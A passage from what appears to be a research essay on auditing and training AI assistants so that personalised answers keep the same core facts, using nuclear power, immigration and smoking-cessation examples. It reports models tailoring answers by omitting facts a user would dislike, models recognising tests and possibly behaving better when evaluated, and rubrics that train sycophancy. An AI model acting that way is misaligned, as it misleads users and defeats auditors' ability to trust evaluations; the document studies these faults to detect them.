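Deciding who should draw up the lists is harder. A company could do it quickly, but would gain great influence over what the public believes. Experts have more authority in medicine, where organisations such as Cochrane already publish agreed summaries, than on subjects where many people distrust them. The public could also take part. OpenAI used public input when it revised the Model Spec in September 2025, according to the *Model Release Notes*, though it asked about models' behaviour, not the facts on particular questions.

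No panel could write a list for every question people ask, but one might write lists for the few hundred questions where mistakes do the most damage, such as those about vaccines and voting. A model could draft the rest, and would have to do so before receiving any information about the user. It should store each list and reuse it, since a list redrafted each time would vary by chance. Publishing the lists with their sources would let anyone challenge them.

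The list should fix the certainty of each claim as well as its content. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the world's governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. An assistant could attach a level like this to each claim and then choose words to suit the reader. For example, "scientists are almost sure" and "very likely (over 90 per cent)" can express the same level. The assistant should not switch to "some scientists think" just because the user is a sceptic, since that phrase doesn't express the same certainty.

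A range is harder to simplify than a probability, but the AI should still convey it in some form. For later deaths from Chernobyl, it can give the engineer the published estimates and tell the child "probably thousands, but nobody knows exactly how many", which is much better than a single figure.

Short answers often can't hold the whole list of claims. The best solution is to rank the claims by importance once, for all users, and cut from the bottom. Two people who ask for one sentence then get the same one or two claims. The ranking has to be fair wherever an answer might stop. If the first three claims all favoured nuclear power, every short answer would be one-sided, even if the full list were balanced. A short answer should also mention that there is more, so that readers don't mistake two claims for all the evidence.

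### Eight core claims about nuclear power

The list below applies this to the question "Is nuclear power safe?" The figures come from Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford; the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR; the World Health Organization (WHO); the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); and the Japanese government. The claims are in order of importance, so a short answer would start at the top.

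| Core claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For the same amount of electricity, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal, oil or gas, and about as few as wind or solar | About 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas, and under 0.1 for nuclear and wind (Our World in Data) | Very high for the comparison with fossil fuels; the exact rates are estimates |
| 2. Severe accidents are rare, but one can force many people from their homes and contaminate land for decades | Chernobyl displaced more than 300,000 people (UNSCEAR) | Very high that it can happen; low on when it might happen again |
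| 3. The waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries have no permanent place for it | Most used fuel is in temporary storage (IAEA) | Very high; lower on how well underground stores will last |
| 4. Chernobyl killed about thirty people within months, and later cancers have probably killed or will kill thousands | Up to 4,000 later deaths among the most exposed people (WHO); some estimates for all of Europe reach tens of thousands | Very high for the early deaths; low for the later total |
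| 5. At Fukushima, the evacuation did much more harm than the radiation | No illness among residents that UNSCEAR could attribute to radiation; more than 2,000 deaths linked to the evacuation and its aftermath (Japanese government) | High |
| 6. The risk depends on the design of the reactor and on who runs and inspects it | Chernobyl had no containment building, the strong outer shell that most reactors have (IAEA) | Very high |
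| 7. A plant that is working normally gives its neighbours much less radiation than nature does | Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year on average (UNSCEAR) | Very high |
| 8. Past deaths can't show how likely a worse accident or an attack is | Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022, and the IAEA has repeatedly warned of the danger there | High that the risk exists; low on its size |

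The first claim includes comparisons with both coal and wind, because a reader who sees only one may get the wrong impression. The list leaves out low carbon emissions because, although they are a strong argument for nuclear power, they concern climate change, and few readers would change their view of reactor safety after learning about them.

Another omission is more debatable. A German study published in 2008 found that children under five who lived within five kilometres of a nuclear plant were about twice as likely as others to develop leukaemia. The radiation was far too weak to explain this, and studies in other countries have given mixed results. The finding would probably not change a typical reader's conclusion, since the disease is rare and the cause unknown. But it could matter to a resident with a baby, so the address is a good reason to include both the finding and the doubts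 about it.

All four of the original answers to the nuclear question fall short of the list, for different reasons.

| Reader | What the answer contained | Judgement | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Splitting atoms, rare accidents, coal smoke | Nearly passes, as a short answer | Waste, and the people who had to leave home |
| Engineer | Deaths per terawatt-hour, core-damage estimates, cooling systems | Fails, because technical detail has replaced core claims | Waste, evacuations and the range of estimates for Chernobyl |
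| Opponent | Chernobyl, Fukushima, waste | Fails, because the user's opinion has removed the most important comparison | The death rates of coal and wind |
| Resident | Evacuation zones, sirens, iodine tablets | Fails, because local advice has replaced the answer | The core claims, before the local advice |

A version for the child could still be short: "Nuclear power has hurt far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity, because coal smoke makes people ill. But very bad accidents can happen. After one at Chernobyl in 1986, hundreds of thousands of people had to leave their homes. Nuclear power also leaves waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, so people have to store it carefully. There's more to know if you want it."

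This contains the first three claims in about seventy words. The engineer's answer might be ten times longer, but nothing in it would contradict what the child was told.

### Two checks a model could run on itself

Before sending an answer, a model could list the facts in its draft and note what it would drop, add or state less firmly if a different person had asked, and why. Every change needs a relevant circumstance or an explicit request to justify it.

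If the model imagines that the opponent of nuclear power is a supporter instead, it would add the comparison with coal. The user's opinion is the only reason for that change, so the opponent's answer should include the comparison too. If the model imagines that the resident lives far from any reactor, it would drop the evacuation advice. The difference in address justifies that change, so the advice can stay in the resident's answer.

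A model may predict its own behaviour badly, so this check is more reliable if the model actually writes the second answer and compares the two. Writing both answers takes roughly twice the computation, and some of the differences will be due to chance. A company might do this only for questions about health, law and politics.

The swap works well for missing facts but less well for framing, because two answers can contain the same facts and still leave different impressions. To catch more differences in framing, the model also checks whether either reader would reasonably feel misled on seeing both answers side by side.

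The child who sees the engineer's answer finds much more detail but nothing that contradicts the simple version. The opponent who sees the supporter's answer has good reason to ask why nobody mentioned coal. The landowners in the experiment by Rogers and colleagues reacted similarly once they learned the truth.

The word "reasonably" matters because a committed opponent may feel misled by any answer that includes coal deaths. A model that tried to avoid this would go back to telling people what they want to hear. A complaint is reasonable only if it is about something the answer left out or distorted.

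KIberblick reports that the October 2026 Model Spec sets a similar standard, under which users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. The standard compares a user's answer with the one the same person would have got without a profile, which a model can produce more easily than an answer for an imaginary stranger.

Neither check will find a mistake that appears in both answers. If the model omits waste from every answer, the swap changes nothing and the two readers have no reason to complain. Only a list of core claims from outside the conversation can reveal the omission.

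### When people dispute the list itself

Most experts would accept something close to the eight nuclear claims. "Does immigration lower wages?" is harder, because people on each side can list true claims and think the other side's list misses the point. A supporter of immigration might begin with its effect on average wages, which most studies find to be small. A critic might begin with workers who left school early, because they are more likely to compete with new arrivals.

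One way to build a common list is to have each side nominate claims and let the other side challenge whether they are true, but not whether they are important. Claims that survive go on the list, up to a fixed number from each side. For this question, it might contain these:

- Over ten years or more, immigration has little effect on the average wages of people born in the country. This was the conclusion of a large review by the US National Academies in 2016.
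- Where wages do fall, the people most likely to lose are earlier immigrants and workers who didn't finish secondary school.
- Economists disagree about how large those losses are. Some studies of the 125,000 Cubans who arrived in Florida in 1980 find almost no effect on wages in Miami, while another finds a steep fall for the least educated men.
- The effect depends on how many people come, how quickly, and what skills they have.

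A liberal and a conservative would both get all four. A roofer who left school at 16 could get more detail on the second, because education is a relevant circumstance here. The model should also choose its own terms instead of copying the user's. Few campaigners will be satisfied with "immigrants without legal status", but it is accurate, and using it for everyone avoids the shifts that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found when they changed loaded terms.

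If this procedure lets each side nominate the same number of claims, a side with poor evidence gets as much space as one with good evidence. On whether vaccines cause autism, that would be seriously misleading. OpenAI's requirement to give views attention in proportion to the evidence is better, but someone has to judge the evidence, and people who distrust that judge will distrust the list.

The rule can't prevent the list from being biased. If it were, everyone would get the same biased answer, but critics on both sides could find the bias by asking the question once.

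### Can the model simply tell users?

An assistant could also disclose how it has personalised an answer and let users judge. KIberblick reports that under the new Model Spec, the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately, and should state an uncertain assumption or ask about it where the matter is sensitive. But Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as working in what the model knows "silently or naturally" when possible. In most conversations the user has to ask first, and an opponent of nuclear power who doesn't suspect an omission has no reason to do so.

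The model's reply may also be wrong, because a language model can't directly observe why it chose one fact over another. Software can more reliably record which notes went into the model's input, but that record doesn't show how the notes affected the answer.

Telling a user why an answer was adapted can expose private information if she shares the answer. KIberblick describes a Model Spec example in which a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A line such as "I've adapted this because of your pregnancy" at the top of a shared answer would reveal it. The notice therefore has to be visible to the user but kept out of anything she forwards.

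Disclosure is most useful for differences that the rule allows. If the AI says "I've added evacuation advice because you live near the plant," the resident has a chance to correct an old address. A similar notice can remind a user of a conservative setting they had forgotten.

Notifying users helps much less with differences that the rule forbids. An opponent of nuclear power who reads "I've taken your interest in renewable energy into account" wouldn't learn that the answer leaves out a comparison with coal. A more specific notice, such as "I've left out a comparison in which nuclear power does much better than coal", would reveal most of the missing fact, so the assistant could simply include the comparison.

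## How can paired-user comparisons test a model?

In a paired-user comparison, an auditor puts the same question to a model as two users who differ in one cue, such as whether they support or oppose nuclear power, then compares the answers. Users can't make this comparison themselves because they don't see the answers other people get. A model's answers to the same user can also vary, so the auditor needs many answers for each user and has to decide in advance what to count.

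### The steps of an audit

1. Choose the questions and write the core claims for each one before seeing any answers. Mark which side, if any, each claim favours.
2. Create two users who differ in one cue, such as a stored note that the user supports or opposes nuclear power.
3. Ask the question many times as each user, starting a new chat every time.
4. Split the answers into separate claims and match these to the list. Whoever does this, a person or a model, shouldn't know which user got which answer.
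5. For each core claim, record whether it appears, whether it is correct, how certain it sounds and where in the answer it comes. Count refusals separately.
6. Compare the difference between the two users with the difference between repeated answers to one user.
7. Test whether the differences lean towards the views the model would expect each user to hold.

The auditor has to list the facts to check before reading the answers, because anyone who has already read them can always find some fact that only one user got. The auditor also has to count refusals separately from missing facts, because a model that refuses one time in five has a different fault from one that always answers but leaves out a fifth of the facts.

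It also helps to include a control pair, two users whose difference shouldn't matter, such as the football teams they support. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat legally equivalent situations in different countries, used control pairs. Qwen3.5-122B had a bias score of 4.96 on the main pairs but also 2.85 on the controls, so only the remaining 2.11 points are evidence of bias.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps for advice on quitting smoking. They wrote twelve self-descriptions, including a 16-year-old who had moved from vaping to cigarettes and a 40-year-old lung specialist who smoked in secret. Posing as each person, they asked six models four questions, five times with an extra instruction to give everyone the same core facts and five times without it. Software searched the 2,880 answers for seven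 kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms.

Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22 per cent of its answers to teenagers and 88 per cent of its answers to people aged 40 or 68. The other five models also named them least often to teenagers. Age may justify some of this gap, because US regulators haven't approved these drugs for adolescents. But a model can name the drugs to a teenager and explain that they aren't approved for that age group.

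Five of the six models also gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.2 out of seven facts and experts 2.7, perhaps because it omitted facts that experts would be expected to know. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute the gap to expertise alone. An audit can avoid this problem by changing one cue at a time.

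An audit should report how many facts people get as well as how equally they get them, because a model could eliminate the gap between groups by giving nobody any facts. In their results, the extra instruction shrank the gap between age groups in Grok 4.3's answers from 0.69 facts to 0.29, but the average number of facts also fell, from 6.1 to 5.5.

### Eight claims in a hundred answers

Suppose an auditor asks a model "Is nuclear power safe?" 50 times as a supporter of nuclear power and 50 times as an opponent, then checks each answer for the eight core claims. The counts below are invented.

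| Core claim (shortened) | Favours nuclear power? | Answers to the supporter | Answers to the opponent | Difference in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far fewer deaths than coal, about as few as wind | Yes | 46 | 31 | +0.30 |
| 2. Rare accidents can force many people from their homes | No | 44 | 48 | −0.08 |
| 3. Waste stays dangerous for thousands of years | No | 41 | 47 | −0.12 |
| 4. Chernobyl's early deaths and later cancers | No | 40 | 44 | −0.08 |
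| 5. Fukushima's evacuation did more harm than its radiation | Yes | 27 | 19 | +0.16 |
| 6. Risk depends on design and operator | Neither | 30 | 29 | +0.02 |
| 7. Little radiation from a normal plant | Yes | 24 | 15 | +0.18 |
| 8. Past deaths can't rule out something worse | No | 12 | 18 | −0.12 |

Coverage is the share of answers that contain a claim. For the first claim:

difference = 46/50 − 31/50 = 0.92 − 0.62 = 0.30

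The standard error estimates how much this difference would typically vary if the auditor ran the whole test again:

standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 50 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.079

95 per cent interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or about 0.15 to 0.45

The true gap could therefore be 50% smaller or larger than the observed gap, but it is very unlikely to be zero. With ten answers per user and counts of nine and six, the difference would still be 0.30, but the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.66. Because that interval includes zero, the auditor could not conclude that there is a gap.

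This calculation already allows for same-user variation, since the standard error is based on how much the answers to each user vary. The auditor can also subtract that variation directly. Two randomly drawn answers, one to each user, differ on whether they include the coal comparison 40 per cent of the time (0.92 × 0.38 + 0.08 × 0.62). Two answers to the same user differ 15 per cent of the time for the supporter and 47 per cent for the opponent, an average of 31 per cent. Only 9 of the 40 percentage points are therefore due to who was asking. If two friends compared screenshots and found a difference, it would mostly be due to chance, even though the gap in coverage is large.

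Testing eight claims gives eight chances of a false alarm. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625. A gap as large as the one for coal would arise by chance less than once in a thousand audits, so it is still significant after the correction. The gaps for the other seven claims would not be significant even without it.

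Correcting for multiple comparisons matters even more in larger audits. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that a model wrote as a left-leaning, a neutral and a conservative editor. It made 648 comparisons, and about 32 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance alone. After correction, 37 were still significant and in the expected direction.

The seven small differences may still matter together. Every claim that favours one side is more common in the answers to the user who already holds that view. One measure of this slant is the average difference on favourable claims minus the average difference on unfavourable ones:

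slant = 0.21 − (−0.10) = 0.31

To test whether chance could produce a slant of 0.31, the auditor can randomly split the hundred answers into two groups of fifty and recalculate the slant, repeating this several thousand times. If hardly any of the random splits reach 0.31, the user's opinion is the likely cause. Keeping each answer whole accounts for links between its claims, such as when a long passage on waste leaves less room for coal.

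An audit needs more data to rule out a difference between users than to detect one. If the coal comparison appeared in 46 of 50 answers to both users, the confidence interval for the difference would run from −11 to +11 percentage points, so the model might still omit the comparison 10 points more often for the opponent. With 200 answers to each user, the margin would fall to about 5 points.

### What should a difference in reading level produce?

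If the two users are a child and an engineer, only the wording, examples and extra detail should change. Coverage of the core claims should differ no more than would be expected by chance, and any small gaps shouldn't favour either side of the debate. The answers should be equally accurate, and the model should rarely refuse either user and refuse both at the same rate.

Answer length complicates the comparison, because a seventy-word answer for a child has room for about three core claims, while the engineer's may contain all eight. The auditor can ask for answers of the same length or compare only the claims that the shorter answer has room for. Suppose the first three claims appear in 47, 46 and 44 of the child's answers and in 48, 47 and 46 of the engineer's, while the seventh appears in 5 of the child's and 40 of the engineer's. The model passes because it shortened the child's answers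 by leaving out claims from the end of the list. It would fail if the child's answers regularly included the seventh claim but left out the third.

The auditor should also compare how certain the two answers are, ignoring differences in wording. If the model tells a child that Chernobyl's later deaths were "probably thousands" and gives an engineer a range of estimates, the auditor should treat the answers as equally certain.

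### Which measure should the auditor use?

Matching claims is slow, so many researchers use quicker measures. One is embedding similarity, the cosine score that Banyas and colleagues used. Suppose an answer's embedding has three numbers, for how much the answer concerns accidents, coal and household objects. The standard answer is (6, 2, 0). A faithful version for a child adds a comparison with a kettle, which makes it (6, 2, 4). A version for the opponent drops coal, which makes it (6, 0, 0).

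standard and child: (6×6 + 2×2 + 0×4) ÷ (√40 × √56) ≈ 0.85

standard and opponent: (6×6 + 2×0 + 0×0) ÷ (√40 × √36) ≈ 0.95

The misleading answer looks more faithful than the honest one. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such neat meanings, but by those numbers, Claude's library-card analogy also counted as a change of content.

| Measure | If an answer adds the kettle | If an answer drops the coal comparison | Another weakness |
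|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Treats it as a change of content | May hardly change | Opposite claims can use the same words |
| Overlap of named people, places and organisations | No change | No change, because the comparison contains no names | Ignores what the answer says about each name |
| Keyword search | No change | Drops, unless "coal" occurs elsewhere | Can't tell a recommendation from a warning |
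| Claim-by-claim comparison | No change, if the matching is accurate | Drops | Misses most framing |
| AI judge asked an open question | Can recognise the analogy | Often overlooks it | Depends on the judge and its instructions |

When Yousefi and colleagues instructed six models not to recommend prescription drugs to pregnant smokers, five still named the drugs, mostly to warn against them. The software searched for keywords and counted each warning as a mention, so the researchers had to read answers themselves to tell warnings from recommendations.

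Banyas and colleagues used the average similarity of their 25 models as the pass mark. That ranks models against each other, so if every model left coal out of the opponent's answers, many would still pass. A limit on the difference in coverage, such as 5 percentage points for any core claim, relates directly to what readers miss.

### How reliable are claim extraction and AI judges?

Models are good at extracting claims accurately but less good at extracting all of them. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers and found only one that misrepresented the answer, though 13 others were hard to understand out of context. *ReqGenX* (2026) split software specifications into single statements and found fewer than 3 per cent unsupported in most tests. But the statements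 covered only 76 to 94 per cent of the content, even in the two sets of documents with the highest coverage.

Missed claims do little harm if the extractor misses them equally often for both users. If it overlooks one claim in ten, the coal gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.27. Unequal misses are worse because they can create a false gap. Suppose the child and the engineer both get the coal comparison in 92 per cent of answers, but the extractor overlooks it in a quarter of the simply worded answers and a tenth of the technical ones. The audit would then show rates of 69 and 83 per cent. A person should therefore check a sample of the extractions for each type of user.

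The instructions to the extractor also affect the result. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), earlier comparisons gave different extraction models different instructions, which created unfair differences of up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs its extraction model to leave out hedges. That makes sense for checking whether claims have support, but in an audit it would turn "coal probably kills more people" and "coal kills more people" into the same claim. An auditor has to keep the hedges or score certainty separately.

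Even people find it hard to count missing claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people's ratings of the quality of extracted claims had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but their counts of missing claims had a correlation of 0.58.

AI judges are particularly weak at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what someone had removed from a text, and they did poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same problem in medicine. They took consultation notes that they had checked against the transcripts, removed a fact from some copies, and added or altered something in others. A judge with the transcript should rate the damaged copy below the intact one. Counting ties as half, eight versions of an AI judge did so for 79 to 94 per cent of additions and alterations, but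 for only 50 to 63 per cent of omissions. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Asking the judge to look for missing information, rewording the request and taking eight votes did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking each one against the note helped much more. The best version found 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the complete ones.

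Omissions are easier to find when the auditor has a list of core claims, because the judge doesn't have to work out which facts belong in the answer. The auditor can ask whether the answer says that coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, which is a better question than whether anything is missing. But the method still overlooks most omissions in medical notes, so it needs human checks before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

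A list misses any difference that nobody thought to put on it, such as a false claim that only one user got. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) has a judge read several answers to each user, compare their substantive points and note any refusals, while allowing for variation between one user's answers. This is a sensible second check. Judges are less suitable for deciding whether users liked the adaptation. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges predicted real users' satisfaction with personalised research reports no better than a rule that always gave the more common answer.

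### Different cues for the same group

An audit that uses only one cue to signal a user's group may reach a conclusion that another cue for the same group would reverse. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked three models whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request and whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. The researchers conveyed the user's race or gender in up to four ways, and the correct answer never depended on either.

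| Cue for a Black user | Example | How often Llama 3.1 inferred a Black user | How often GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A stored note that the user is a Black male | 99% | 99% |
| First name | A stored note that the user's name is Tyrone | 5–11%, depending on the list of names | 9–36% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 15% | 10% |
| Earlier conversation | Real chats with a Black user | Under 2% | Under 2% |

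Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue about a user's race changed the model's answers compared with no cue. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.98. When the race was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only 0.66. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it indicated.

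The three subjects and three models made nine combinations. In eight of them, Black users got higher salary figures or more "yes" answers than White users with one cue but lower figures or fewer "yes" answers with another, and random variation couldn't explain the conflict. The same happened in eight combinations for gender. An auditor who used one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

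Cues conflict partly because they convey more than a user's identity. Dialect also changes the question's grammar, and earlier conversations add length and new subjects. The third model, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Amazon's shopping assistant similarly had trouble with questions that left out "is".

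The study has limits for our purpose. Its answers were single words or numbers, so it doesn't show which facts a longer answer would include. Software translated the questions into African American English, although a native speaker reviewed the results. The dialect test compared African American English only with standard English, not with a matching White dialect.

Still, the lesson applies to politics. An auditor of the nuclear question could signal that a user opposes nuclear power through a stored note, a hostile phrasing, an earlier chat about a protest, or a plain statement of opinion. The developer should look at how the model handles loaded questions if the answer omits coal only after the hostile phrasing, and at the memory system if it omits coal only with the stored note. An average across all four would hide which signal caused the omission.

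### Tests that vary the request

AI companies' best-known tests of political bias also use pairs, but they mostly change what the user asks for. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' approach to healthcare, and the other to argue for the Republicans'. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence.

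| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

We can learn little about a shared factual baseline from these scores, because the test compares viewpoints and never compares the answers two people get to the same question. The standard behind the test has the same limitation.

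The grading is also open to question, since a Claude model graded Claude. Anthropic checked the grading with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on 85 per cent. But an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer politely failed to do what the user had asked, or one side got a clearly more persuasive text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reused Anthropic's prompts, warns that a Claude grader may favour a related Claude model's writing.

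Anthropic acknowledges that it tested mainly American politics, with one short prompt at a time, and that political bias has no agreed definition. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* adds that an accurate model can look biased when the facts favour one side. A test that requires equally strong evidence in both answers of a pair could reward a model for making a weak case look strong.

Equally helpful answers can also frame their subjects unequally. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and Islam. It attributed the harms of Christianity to the religion and its institutions, but those of Islam to particular governments, movements and interpretations. The researchers listed 38 such framing techniques and had a judge look for them in pairs of answers on matched topics. They also ran Anthropic's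 pairs on newer models.

| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Consistency of framing on Phan and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% |

The two columns use different scales and prompts, so the size of the gap means little, but a high score on the first doesn't guarantee a high score on the second. The framing scores are also limited because matched topics can differ. Socialism and capitalism, for example, have different histories, so fair answers about them won't be symmetrical. Comparing paired users avoids this problem because both ask about the same thing and the facts don't change.

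OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing user cues. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic written in five slants from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, two older models scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Strongly worded liberal prompts caused the most bias.

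The five prompts on a topic are often different questions, though. One immigration prompt is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?", while another is about why conservatives oppose immigration. Good answers to these would contain different facts, so an auditor couldn't use them to compare core claims. The grader also scores each answer separately, which would make small omissions that favour each user's side hard to notice.

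OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

People, rather than models, can judge slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that users saw several popular models as left-leaning. Their ratings measure trust well, but a reader who sees only one answer can't notice what it omits.

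### Real users and invented ones

Most audits invent their users and send questions through the developers' programming interface, which lacks the consumer app's memory and hidden instructions. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared answers obtained this way with those that 800 people got from their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the question asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of answers through the interface but only 35 per cent of those from real accounts.

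Factual answers varied too. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, real accounts gave all four possible answers. This isn't a typical result, because the researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently. The accounts may also have differed from the interface in more than their memories.

Wang and colleagues also simulated users by adding a profile or a person's old chats to the prompt. Simulated profiles made recommendations even more varied than real accounts did. GPT-4o mini also answered 514 questions from a standard knowledge test, both for ten simulated users with chat histories and in ten attempts without a user. For 23 per cent of the questions, at least one simulated user got an answer that never came up in the attempts without a user. Any long extra text might have a similar effect, which is another reason to include a control pair.

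Auditors can see what answers real accounts receive, but they can't tell why the answers differ, because any two users differ in hundreds of ways. Asking a question fifty times on a real account would also change the memory the auditor wants to test. A good compromise is to take a realistic profile, including details such as favourite bands and unfinished job applications, and change one entry. If the model stops mentioning coal when "supports nuclear power" becomes "opposes nuclear power", the auditor knows that the edit caused the omission and can be fairly confident that the same would happen to a real user.

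Another disadvantage of invented users is that the model may recognise them as invented. Models often remarked on the mismatched users in the test by Akpinar and colleagues, and they usually guessed that Törnberg and Schimmel's questions came from someone doing research. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic (2026) lists awareness of evaluations among the things it investigated in Claude Opus 4.6.

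An auditor can make a test harder to recognise by placing the cue where the product normally puts it, using questions that real people have asked, and leaving the user's politics out of the question. Each chat should contain only one side of the pair, so that nothing in it reveals a comparison. Keeping some questions secret also helps, because a company could train its model on the published ones.

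### Who could run an audit?

The company behind the assistant is technically best placed to run these comparisons, because it has the real memory system and can copy a profile, change one entry and generate hundreds of answers without affecting anyone's account. But it also has a commercial reason to choose questions that are unlikely to expose problems, or to withhold bad results.

Anyone can rerun Anthropic's political test because the company published the prompts and grading instructions. But an outside researcher who wants to test memory has to imitate it or recruit volunteers. As a start, Anthropic is working with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

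Cost is a smaller obstacle. A test with a hundred questions, two users, four kinds of cue and fifty answers per combination would need 40,000 answers, a tiny fraction of the number Tonneau and colleagues collected. Writing good core claims for a hundred questions would probably take longer than running the models.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a stored profile may include details of a person's illnesses, debts and political opinions, and removing the name doesn't make months of conversation anonymous. Volunteers who share their chats can't consent for the friends and relatives they mention. Testing for political slant with real users would also require someone to label them by their politics, which many would reasonably refuse.

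Wang and colleagues want companies to give researchers anonymised profiles, or artificial ones with the same mix of contents as real ones. Artificial profiles are safer, but outsiders would have to trust the company's word that they resemble real ones. A company could also let an independent auditor submit questions, core claims and the profile entry to change. The company would then run the test on profiles that never leave its servers and return only the counts. The auditor would learn, without reading anyone's conversations, that coal appeared in 46 answers to supporters and 31 to opponents.

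## Can a model be trained to keep the facts fixed and adapt the explanation?

If an audit shows that a model leaves coal out of its answers to opponents of nuclear power, the developer can retrain the model, adjust its internal state while it runs, or change the information it receives about the user. Most evidence on them comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well any of these methods would preserve core claims in ordinary answers.

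### Why do models learn to agree?

Companies turn a language model into an assistant partly by training it on people's choices between two or more answers. If people tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, the model will learn to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this tendency in three public collections of such choices, grading how much each answer agreed with the user's claims.

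| Collection | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (more − less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is reasonable. When a Chatbot Arena user made a valid factual claim, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.2 points, but agreeing with a valid claim is correct. Agreeing with invalid claims about morals or relationships is more worrying. For these the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference depends on who rates the answers and what they have to judge. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy the choices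 cause.

AI judges now do much of this rating, using written criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

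They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, twice for each value, once with a rubric that stressed the value and once with a rubric that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to follow the value agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9 per cent of answers, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown from 0.34 points at step 10. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows how a kindly worded rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

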